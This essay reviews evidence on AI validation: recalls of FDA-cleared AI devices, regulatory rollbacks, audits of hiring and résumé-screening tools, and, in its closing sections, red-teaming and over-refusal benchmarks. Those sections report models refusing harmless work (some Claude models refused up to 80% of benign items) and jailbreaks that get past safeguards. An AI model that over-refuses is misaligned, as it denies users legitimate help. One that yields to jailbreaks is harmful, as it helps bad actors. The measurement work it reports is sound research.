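*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty devices, or 6.3 percent, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error, with 109 recalls. Some 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

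The researchers sorted devices by whether the FDA's summary reported no validation, a test on past data or a prospective trial. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.6 to 4.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, returned to the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had examined and measured the time from authorization to recall. The raw figures look similar to the earlier result:

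| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

But Ren and colleagues, unlike Lee and colleagues, also accounted for whether a product was software alone or software combined with hardware. Companies recalled 12 percent of the combined products and 2 percent of the software-only ones. Once the model included this and other differences, the gap in recalls between devices with and without a clinical study shrank. For a typical radiology product that combines software and hardware, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 3.7 percent with a study and 4.9 percent without one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. The hazard of recall for devices with no information about a study was 1.39 times that for devices with one, but the interval ran from 0.84 to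 3.52, so the data are compatible with no increase. Ren and colleagues counted this as an increased risk because their model gave at least an 80 percent probability that the ratio was above 1, a fairly low threshold.

Hardware may explain much of the association between missing clinical studies and recalls. About a quarter of the entries on the FDA's list are for imaging systems, such as CT and ultrasound scanners, that have AI built in. Their makers may rely more on engineering tests than on clinical studies, and may recall a scanner because a part overheats. If so, devices without clinical studies would be recalled more often even if their AI made no mistakes.

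Company size could have a similar effect on recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. The researchers suggest that pressure from investors leads such companies to launch too soon. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more units to more hospitals, so more people can notice faults, and have bigger departments for reporting them.

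Testing still plausibly prevents some recalls, since a company that tries its software in a hospital will catch certain errors before customers do. Neither study can show how many recalls it prevents, because companies chose whether to run clinical studies, and more careful companies may both test more and build better products.

Recalls are also a poor measure of whether a device is useful. Companies recall products that malfunction or give wrong readings. They have no reason to recall a scan-reading device that is as accurate as its label states but never changes a patient's treatment. Similarly, most of the 1,051 drugs that failed the effectiveness review had not poisoned patients, so a count of safety complaints would not have identified them.

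### Software that needs no clearance

All of these files concern software that counts as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded from that category some clinical decision support software, which gives doctors information or recommendations about patients. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a law firm's advisory, lists the four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that nobody relies primarily on the software.

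A maker that meets these conditions doesn't have to give the FDA any evidence that its software's recommendations are right. The law relies on the doctor, rather than a performance test, to catch bad advice. This is reasonable for software that looks up a published guideline and shows the relevant page. It is less reasonable for a model that combines dozens of variables, because a doctor can know which variables went into a risk score without knowing whether 30 in 100 patients who score 30 percent fall ill.

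The exemption has grown. Under guidance from 2022, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it supported an urgent decision. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that these conditions had no clear basis in the statute and held back useful products, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA rejected a petition against the guidance in January 2025, but a year later it gave up some of the positions it had defended, the National Law Review noted.

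The FDA issued its new guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in final form in January. Arnold & Porter note that the agency did not ask for public comments first. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold, but it doesn't define "clinically appropriate". One of its examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A tool that predicts such an event within the next 24 hours remains subject to FDA oversight. The agency also dropped an earlier discussion of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The exemption depends on doctors checking the software's reasoning, so evidence that they often don't is relevant to it.

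JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the day after issuing this guidance, the FDA withdrew another document, on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Under that document, developers were to show that the software's output is associated with the condition it concerns, that the software processes its data correctly, and that the output achieves its purpose in the intended population and setting. The document wasn't binding, and device makers still have to satisfy the FDA's reviewers, but it was an unusually clear description of how to validate software.

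### The disclosure rule for health records

Many hospitals get their predictive tools, such as Epic's sepsis alert, as part of their electronic health record software. A different office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), sets the terms for these products through a certification program. Hospitals need certified products to take part in some Medicare programs.

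ONC (2024) added a disclosure rule for predictive tools to this program. The rule was meant to give clinicians a consistent set of facts for judging an algorithm's "fairness, appropriateness, validity, effectiveness, and safety", according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. It covered both harm and performance, and because more than 96 percent of US hospitals use certified software, it reached further than most AI laws do.

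From January 2025, a rule required vendors of certified software to make 31 facts available about each predictive tool they offered. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule, lists these facts, which include who built and paid for the tool, what it is for, which patients it suits, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. The rule also required vendors to manage their tools' risks, but it set no minimum for performance. A vendor with a mediocre model could comply by disclosing how it performed, and a hospital could then decide not to switch it on.

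ONC is now removing both duties. Its proposal would have cut 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and all of the AI "model cards", citing the cards' lack of demonstrated clinical utility (Reed Smith, *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*). The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared in late October. It cuts only 14 criteria (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*) but still removes the model cards. The disclosure duties end on December 28, 2026.

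ONC's main reason for dropping the cards is that clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients. It also argues that compliance discouraged investment, and the government estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion. Most of the people who commented on the proposal opposed dropping the cards, and some pointed out that doctors at the bedside were never the main readers. Hospital committees decide which tools to buy and switch on, and they need to know how a vendor tested its product, so how often doctors opened the cards doesn't measure how much the cards helped those committees.

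ONC also reasons that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. But many of the tools in record software are exempt from FDA review, and Nonalgorithmic observes that the nondiscrimination rule will be the only part of the federal minimum left for these tools. A hospital will then be in much the same position as an employer in New York, with a duty concerning unequal treatment but no right to be told whether the tool works. It can still require the 31 disclosures in its contracts if it has enough bargaining power.

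### The case for the lighter route

Manufacturers and the FDA have serious arguments for not treating software like a drug. Annual authorizations of AI devices rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, by Alshahrani's count. A trial large enough to detect a difference in deaths can take years and thousands of patients. By the time it ends, the maker may have replaced the software several times, and patients will have gone without a tool that might have helped them. When a new version draws a clearer outline around the same tumor, comparing it with the old version on stored scans is probably the right test.

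The FDA has a procedure for such changes. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes how it expects to modify its software and how it will test each modification. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The agency finalized its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. With a plan, a company can correct a fault quickly and has less reason to leave small faults alone to avoid seeking permission.

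Supporters of the lighter route also say that the best way to learn how a product performs is to see it in use. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner who announced the January guidance, wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation" and stressed monitoring after sale. This approach would accept less evidence before sale in exchange for more afterwards.

FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that makers test many AI medical devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that these methods "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". A device's accuracy can fall when a hospital buys new scanners, starts to treat different patients or changes its procedures. The agency asked hospitals and companies which measures they track, where they get their data and what would make them investigate a decline. The request was for discussion only and proposed no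 new requirements. Comments closed on December 1, 2025.

The FDA runs a database of device malfunctions and injuries, but it gives limited warning. Manufacturers must report to it, and doctors can. Ren and colleagues searched it and safety notices from 18 European countries for the 903 devices in their study, and found nothing on 22 of the 43 that companies later recalled. They matched records by company and product name, so they will have missed some. Software errors are also hard to report, because a doctor who trusts the software's all-clear on a scan may never learn that it missed a tumor.

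Lee and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the FDA would grant clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. Companies could still start selling early. This seems to suit software better than a long trial beforehand, though hospitals would have to cope when a product they depended on lost its clearance.

### Devices built on generative AI

Generative AI makes it harder to say what a device is for. A scan reader has one task, whereas a medical chatbot may take a patient's history, suggest a diagnosis and recommend a drug in the same conversation. In an interview in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Deborah Raji, who also led the research on the functionality assumption, criticized testing language models on medical exam questions. Even human doctors' multiple-choice scores don't show how well they practice, and a hospital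 might want a model for a different task, such as summarizing notes. The article cites a review that found only 5 percent of studies of language models in health care used real patient data.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices of this kind and asked for views on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. One idea is to sort devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. Another is for makers to test devices on benchmarks and then confirm the results clinically. No rule has followed yet.

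Industry's reply asks for performance tests, provided that they are narrow. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) opposes judging a model's general "competency" and asks the FDA to test the particular tasks a device is sold for, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. The Chamber warns that badly designed rules would delay useful products and drive investment away. It also wants the FDA to count errors in both directions, such as when a chatbot sends patients to the emergency room unnecessarily or fails to send those who need to go. Both kinds of error harm patients and hospitals. As with Michigan's false fraud accusations, a regulator can count these errors only by finding out which patients needed emergency care.

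The Chamber also asks when a maker could rely on "shadow-mode" evaluation, in which a device runs on real patients' data but their doctors don't see its output. Such a test would be a clear improvement on stored scans and exam questions, because it uses the hospital's own patients and equipment. But it can't show whether the device makes patients healthier, because nobody acts on its recommendations.

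## Outside tests of hiring tools

Outside researchers can rarely get employers' ratings of job performance, but they can test a hiring tool without them. Anyone who can buy access to the tool can submit altered or invented applications and study the scores. If the same person gets very different scores for reasons unrelated to the job, the scores can't be measuring what the vendor says they measure.

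### Two personality predictors

Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, tested Crystal and Humantic AI, two products that predicted applicants' personalities from the text of a résumé or LinkedIn profile. Employers could describe an ideal candidate and rank applicants by how well they matched. Both products scored applicants on DiSC, a model with four traits (Dominance, Influence, Steadiness and Conscientiousness). According to the DiSC website, the scores are "not recommended for pre-employment screening". Both vendors advertised accuracy of 80 percent or more but explained little about how they had measured it.

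The researchers tested an assumption that the vendors themselves relied on, without disputing that personality is measurable or that it predicts success at work. Both products let employers compare an applicant scored from a résumé with one scored from a LinkedIn profile, which makes sense only if one person would get about the same scores from either. A product that fails this test can't be valid, but consistent scores may still be worthless. Humantic AI's scores from Twitter accounts, for example, didn't change at all over seven to nine months, which doesn't show that they predict how someone will behave at work.

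The test subjects were 94 graduate students in technical fields at New York University, and most supplied both a résumé and a LinkedIn profile. Between November 2020 and September 2021, the researchers submitted pairs of inputs that differed, as far as possible, only in one irrelevant respect. Their subscriptions to the two products cost about $3,000.

They compared each pair of scores by rank correlation, which is 1 if both versions put people in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. In a standard psychometrics textbook, Nunnally and Bernstein accept 0.80 for comparing groups, but for decisions about individuals they call 0.90 the bare minimum and 0.95 the desirable standard. If an employer shortlists the top quarter of applicants on one trait and the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.90 means that about 77 percent of the people on one version's shortlist would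 also be on the other's. At 0.23, the overlap would be about 35 percent, compared with 25 percent under random selection.

| What changed | Crystal, lowest and highest trait | Humantic AI, lowest and highest trait |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | above 0.98 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
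| Same résumé, a month later | identical | above 0.96 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Crystal gave some people different personality scores depending on whether they sent a PDF or plain text. The PDF roughly doubled the Steadiness score for two people, from about 30 to about 60, and roughly halved it for two others. The median Steadiness score was 22 or 23 in every run, so an auditor who compared only medians would have missed these differences.

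Humantic AI handled different file formats well, but a LinkedIn link in a résumé changed its scores drastically. The software was apparently taking information from LinkedIn instead of the résumé. It also stored the connection between the LinkedIn profile and any email address it found. When the researchers later submitted a page that was blank except for the email address, the software returned the same personality scores. In one case it attached a student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of one of the student's references.

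Faults in the tools are only part of the explanation for some of the low correlations. People update their LinkedIn profiles over seven to ten months, though their personalities probably change much less. The researchers ran some of the Humantic AI comparisons four months apart, so a change to the model could have contributed. The table's comparison of Humantic AI's scores from résumés and LinkedIn profiles covers only the 27 people whose résumés didn't mention LinkedIn. The participants were also all technical students at one university, and similar people are harder to rank consistently, though employers often have to choose among similar applicants too. None of this justifies the low correlation between Crystal's scores from résumés and LinkedIn profiles, which the researchers collected on the same day.

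These results describe the products as they were in 2020 and 2021, so they are poor evidence about what the companies sell now. No later independent test of either product appears to be public.

### English scores for answers in German

Hilke Schellmann, a journalist and one of Rhea's co-authors, tried a simpler test for MIT Technology Review in 2021. Reporters advertised a fake office job through two interview products, MyInterview and Curious Thing, and Schellmann applied for it. Gizmodo reported that Curious Thing gave Schellmann 8.5 out of 9 for English competency after an interview in English. Schellmann then answered by reading aloud from a German Wikipedia page about psychometrics and scored 6 out of 9. Rhea and colleagues mention that the software also gave English competency scores to answers in Chinese.

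MyInterview rated an applicant who spoke German a 73 percent match for the job. *Danke for the Interview*, a short account of the test, reports that the tool transcribed her German as nonsense such as "Sociology, does it iron?" A company spokesperson said that the algorithm had inferred personality from the applicant's voice, not from what she said. If so, the tool could rate an applicant a good match for an office job regardless of her answers.

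One reporter's interviews can't show how often either product misjudged real applicants, few of whom would answer in the wrong language. Curious Thing's score did fall when the reporter stopped speaking English, but a tool that gives two-thirds of full marks for English to answers that contain no English is unlikely to separate good English from very good English.

### Audits that vendors commissioned

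At about the same time, two large vendors paid for outside audits. Pymetrics, which assessed applicants through computer games, funded a team at Northeastern University. HireVue hired ORCAA, an algorithm-auditing consultancy, to examine its pre-built assessments. Rhea and colleagues note that both audits focused mainly on bias, and that auditors often design such work around a company's public promises. Pymetrics had promised to screen its models for adverse impact using the four-fifths rule, so the Northeastern team checked whether it did.

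That is a legitimate question, and the team had access to the company's code to answer it. But neither audit set out to test whether high scorers turn out to be better workers, or whether an applicant who took the assessment twice would get the same result. A cooperating vendor could have provided repeat scores fairly easily. Humantic AI discovered the Rhea audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined so that they could stay independent and keep control of the question they were studying, although this meant giving up possible access to the model and its data.

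### Language models that read résumés

A recruiter can now paste résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and ask which applicant is best. Most research on this practice has measured only disparities between groups. In one widely cited study, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) gave language models résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. The models significantly favored names associated with white people in 85 percent of tests, and names associated with women in 11 percent. Because the applicants' qualifications were identical, the test could not measure whether the models would recognize a better-qualified applicant.

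Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested both whether language models choose the better résumé and whether they are biased by race or sex. They collected 186 real job descriptions and had language models write a résumé meeting each job's requirements. They then made weaker versions by deleting one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding preferred ones. Because they had made the changes, they knew which résumé in each pair was better. They also made pairs with equal qualifications but different signals of race and sex. The nine models tested could choose either résumé or decline to choose.

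When the résumés differed by one qualification, the models picked the better one in 44 to 93 percent of pairs, depending on the model and on which system had written the résumés. When they differed by three, the range was 73 to 99 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall, followed closely by GPT-5. Most models erred by refusing to choose, which is less harmful than picking the weaker applicant as long as a person then reads both résumés. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was the exception. It picked the weaker résumé in about two-thirds of its mistakes.

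For software engineering jobs, Llama 3.3 70B correctly declined to choose in 96 percent of equal pairs, one of the best results. But it found the better résumé in only 72 percent of unequal pairs, the worst of all nine models, because it often declined to choose in those too. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at finding the better résumé, but when it had to choose between equal ones, it picked some groups more often than others. GPT-5 did well on both measures. Models that showed a gap between groups generally chose white men least often, the opposite of what earlier work found. Castleman and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected.

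The researchers conclude that validity and fairness are "analytically separable", and their results support this, since a good score on one didn't guarantee a good score on the other. But they define a valid screener as one that responds to relevant qualifications and ignores irrelevant characteristics, including race and sex. Under that definition, a check for bias is part of a check for validity, though it can't replace the rest. They also suggest that auditors could use their method to measure validity and fairness "as required by" New York's Local Law 144, but the law requires only the group comparisons.

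*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) updates the PDF test. The researchers invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's résumé in five ways without changing the facts, including a wordier version, an AI-polished one and one with the layout errors that file conversion can cause. Six small open models scored every résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores in pairs.

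The best performer, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked the stronger candidate higher in 78 percent of pairs, but changing the presentation changed the result in 30 percent of its comparisons. For the other models, 29 to 46 percent of results changed in the main tests. These percentages measure instability, not error, because they include ties that became preferences and changes that may have corrected a mistake. Two old-fashioned programs that count matching words changed only 4 and 5 percent of their results, but they were close to useless because they ranked the stronger candidate higher less than half the time. They were stable partly because the researchers kept many key phrases in every version.

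All the models in these two studies are now old or small. Castleman and colleagues found that larger and newer models generally did better, so today's best models would probably score higher on both tests. But real résumés are harder. On résumés that people had posted to Reddit, the models' success at picking the better one fell by nine percentage points on average.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can tell who has more qualifications on paper. Applicants exaggerate, and some of the best-qualified people turn out to be poor workers. Testing whether a model can detect either problem requires information from outside the résumé.

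### AI interviews and what happened afterwards

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested an interviewing system from micro1, a recruitment platform that employed two of the authors. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview. The researchers randomly chose which applicants' interview reports recruiters would see alongside the résumé. A hiring manager who didn't know which applicants had been shortlisted with a report then interviewed everyone on the shortlist. Of the applicants shortlisted with an AI report, 46 percent passed, compared with 29 percent of those shortlisted without one.

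The gain of 17.5 percentage points is large, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 34. A second experiment, in a normal hiring process with 34,493 applicants, found a gain of 20 points, with an interval that includes zero. The interviews may have helped partly by exposing false claims. About a fifth of the people who completed the interview in the second experiment listed a required skill on their résumé but showed no familiarity with it when the AI asked. A human expert who reviewed 60 recordings agreed with 96 percent of the AI's judgments about whether people had a skill at all. The final interview is an independent measure, but it is also an interview, and the researchers had no data on job performance.

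In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) followed applicants for longer. They advertised three real technology jobs and asked most applicants to record answers to standard questions. A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters both scored 1,019 of the completed interviews. A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn.

An applicant whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. Among people who had been unemployed, the AI score predicted who found work and the recruiters' scores didn't. The paper describes the AI as substantially better at prediction, but the AI score accounted for only 2 percent of the variation in who got a new job, and the recruiters' scores for only 0.6 percent.

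Getting a job elsewhere also doesn't show that an applicant does it well. More than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 used the same interview platform, so some applicants may have got their new jobs partly because the same AI rated them highly again. If that happened often, the tool would look valid because many employers used it.

Recruiters need testing too. When four of the recruiters scored the same 100 applicants, their scores correlated at 0.66, which Avery and colleagues call high agreement. That is well below the 0.90 that Rhea and colleagues required of Crystal and Humantic AI, although agreement between different judges is harder to achieve than consistency in one judge. The recruiters' scores also drifted over the working day.

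The same data show that a bias audit alone can mislead. Men made up 59 percent of the applicants with scored interviews, but only 48 percent of the AI's top quarter. If an employer had shortlisted that quarter, men's impact ratio would have been about 0.64, well below the four-fifths threshold. Under the recruiters' scores, women's ratio would have been about 0.85, which passes. The audit would therefore have flagged only the AI, even though it was a better predictor than the recruiters. Predicting better doesn't prove that the AI's gap between men and women was justified, but the researchers found no sign that its scores predicted success better for one sex than the other.

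An audit of scores also misses applicants who drop out before they are scored. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, 85 percent of applicants confirmed their interest when no interview was required, but only 40 percent completed a recorded interview. Women were about five percentage points less likely than men to complete it, and many highly qualified applicants dropped out. In the experiments by Aka and colleagues, about 75 percent of the people invited to an AI interview did not finish it. An employer could have an accurate tool and equal scores for men and women, and still lose good applicants because of the interview itself.

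The strongest evidence that AI can improve hiring comes from *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026). Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, and the agent belonged to the recruiting firm (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

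Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that they were also 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to be there 30 days later. Those last two increases partly follow from the extra offers. More importantly, the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive, so the firm hadn't simply lowered its standards. However, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, technical problems disrupted about 7 percent of the AI interviews, and recruiters needed about twice as long to review them.

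This study tested for an effect, using a comparison group and outcomes from real jobs. But the AI it tested asked questions and didn't score the answers, so a vendor of automated scores can't use the study as evidence that those scores are valid.

### From a test to an employer's own use

Rhea and colleagues left Crystal's "job fit" score and Humantic AI's "match score" out of their audit, although employers would be most likely to act on these numbers. Both scores depend on how the employer describes its ideal candidate, and outsiders don't know that description or the cut-off the employer uses. One employer might interview everyone with a match above 90 percent, while another ranks applicants by their Steadiness score and rejects all but the top 25. A Steadiness score that jumps from 30 to 60 because of a change in file format could decide whether the second employer rejects an applicant,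 but make no difference at a company whose recruiters ignore the score.

Results for a language model on its own may likewise not apply to a hiring product that uses it, because the vendor may add its own instructions, combine the model with other software or replace it without telling anyone. The employer's applicants may also differ from the test résumés. A failed stability test is still a reason to be cautious about the score, but a good result on invented applicants is weak evidence of how the tool will do with real ones.

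In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) reviewed 40 works on AI in recruitment and tried to match each kind of evidence to the strongest claim it can support. For example, a system that ranks résumés well may help a recruiter without being fit to make the decision. None of the 40 works established that a system can safely make the final hiring decision by itself. Zhao and Wei chose the works for variety, so their counts don't describe the whole field.

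## Red-teaming of general-purpose AI models

The language models in newer hiring products are general-purpose models that people also use to write code, ask about symptoms or find out how to vote. No agency clears them for a particular use the way the FDA clears software that reads medical scans. Developers look for harm largely by red-teaming the models, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour.

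### How a red-team exercise works

The red team first chooses which harms to look for, often from the developer's own usage policy. The list might include help with weapons, fraud or cyberattacks. Harms left off the list are unlikely to appear in the results.

The team then chooses its testers. A biologist or a fraud investigator can judge whether an answer would help a criminal, but other AI models can make far more attempts. OpenAI has used automated red-teaming to look for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards for many different requests.

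Some testers ask for harmful help openly, while others disguise the purpose or spread the request over a long conversation. Results can depend on whether they test the model alone or the finished product, which may include extra instructions and classifiers, separate programs that block certain requests. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in its own app, which adds safety instructions, than when testers used the model directly.

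People or other models then grade the answers. Grading them only as "refused" or "complied" can miss answers that fall in between. In *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a test of biology requests, nine of 18 models sometimes hedged about a risky request but still partly helped.

The developer usually reports a rate. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent, so the share that Astra didn't refuse was about a fifth of Sol's. These prompts were meant to get past the safeguards, so the rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary users get harmful help. Even if 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. That limit applies only to attempts like the testers', and a real attacker can try something else.

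Finally, the developer trains the model on its failures or adjusts the classifiers, and the testers test the model again. They need new prompts because the model may have learned to refuse the old ones without getting better at recognising the harm.

Red-teaming measures how often a model's safeguards stop the outputs they are meant to stop, not how well the product works. A chatbot that resisted every attack in the exercise could still tell a tenant the wrong number of days to respond to an eviction notice, or give someone the wrong drug dose or voter registration deadline. To catch these mistakes, testers would have to ask ordinary questions and look up the right answers.

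### Six chatbots and the same election

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested chatbots both for harm and for whether they work. In June 2026, the researchers put 2,400 prompts about ten US states to six leading models, in English and Spanish. For each state, 15 prompts were plain questions a voter might ask, and five were leading questions built on false or misleading claims, such as claims about tampering with voter rolls. The leading questions resemble a mild red-team exercise.

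The models usually refuted the false claims in the leading questions, and none affirmed such claims more than 4 percent of the time. But 29 percent of their English answers to the plain questions were incomplete, outdated or wrong. The researchers judged that 12 percent could seriously mislead a voter. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as November 4, a day late.

The models gave accurate and complete answers to 71 percent of plain questions in English, but to only 55 percent in Spanish. They refuted false claims about as often in both languages, so an auditor who tested them only with false claims would have concluded that Spanish speakers were getting the same service as English speakers.

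The researchers asked each model each question only once. They chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide. They reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the consumer apps have. These limitations don't explain why the same models did much better on one kind of question than on the other.

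The voting test also shows that poor performance can itself be harmful, because a voter who trusts a wrong deadline may lose the chance to vote. In 2024, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that expert testers had rated about half of the chatbot answers they checked as inaccurate. AI Democracy Projects (2024), the collaboration that ran the test, argued that hundreds of small mistakes are themselves harmful because voters may become so confused that they give up. An auditor who accepts this argument has to check whether a voting chatbot's answers are right, even when auditing only for harm.

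Some wrong answers are harmless. A chatbot that gets the plot of a film wrong has failed at its task without hurting anybody. An auditor would have to decide which mistakes matter, and that depends on what people use the chatbot for.

### A model that refuses everything

A model that refuses every request would be useless, but it would pass any red-team exercise that tests only for harm. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule, can reward a model that refuses nearly every request.

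Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined a benchmark called R-Judge, which gives a model records of what AI agents did and asks whether each record is safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

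In R-Judge, 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them, so its recall is 1, and 52.7 percent of its answers are correct, so its precision is 0.527. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labeled 97 percent of the safe records, while the program labels none of them correctly, yet o3-mini's F1 was only slightly higher, at 0.702. Averaging accuracy on safe records and accuracy on unsafe records instead gives the program 0.5, the same as guessing.

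AgentHarm, another benchmark in the study, measures how much of each harmful task an AI agent completes when told to carry it out. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score of the 18 models compared across three benchmarks, but it is a small model that did little better than guessing on a test of graduate-level science. The score doesn't distinguish an agent that refused from one that tried and failed. Weakness can't fully explain the result, since Mistral Nemo did slightly worse on the science test and had a much worse safety score on AgentHarm. But a buyer who relied on this score could choose an agent that is safe mainly because it can't do much.

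### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model requests it should answer and counting how many it refuses. The first benchmark made for this, XSTest, contained 250 safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones. A crude filter might, for example, block a question about how to kill a process on a computer. OR-Bench used 80,000 prompts and found that models with stronger safeguards also tended to refuse more of the harmless requests.

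*RefusalBench* varies the risk while keeping the task the same. Its 141 prompts come in sets of three. The prompts in a set ask for the same kind of protein-design work, one on a harmless human protein, one on a protein from a dangerous germ, and one on a protein from a toxin or one of the most tightly controlled germs. In May 2026, the refusal rates of 19 models on identical prompts ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent.

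To find out whether a model refuses the right requests, Weidener and colleagues used a statistic called Youden's J:

J = share of risky requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses every request has a J of 0, and so does a model that refuses none. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65 percent lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting the riskiest requests.

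The statistic depends on the labels being right. Many of the prompts in the riskiest group ask for a protein that binds to a toxin, which is also how a scientist might begin work on an antidote. Refusing such a prompt counts as a success, though some biologists would call it a mistake. The researchers, who work for a company, acknowledge that nobody has settled whether such strict filters prevent harm or mostly hinder research.

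More recent tests found high refusal rates in some of the strongest models. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models simulate an environment in text, such as a game or a coding system. In October, four Claude models refused between 41 and 80 percent of the items, and nearly all the refusals cited restrictions on cyber content. The benchmark counts a refusal as a failure, but readers can also use the published figures to compare models on only the items each one answered.

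| Model | Items refused | Score with refusals as failures | Score on answered items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | about 26% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | about 16% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41% | about 22% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80% | about 7% | 37% |

Opus 5.5 appears far better than Opus 5, but the two are almost equal once refusals are excluded. The same is true of the two Fable models. Most of the improvement between versions came from the safeguard blocking harmless work less often. This improves performance for customers, but a test that counted only harmful answers would have missed it.

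Some refusals seem to depend on trivial details of a prompt, such as the order of the options. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a sure payoff and a gamble. In one version of the task, Opus 5.5 refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble was listed first and 1 percent of the time when the sure payoff was. Opus 5 never refused. The researchers left Opus 5.5 out of their analysis and couldn't find out what had gone wrong, because the safety filter's refusals don't include reasons.

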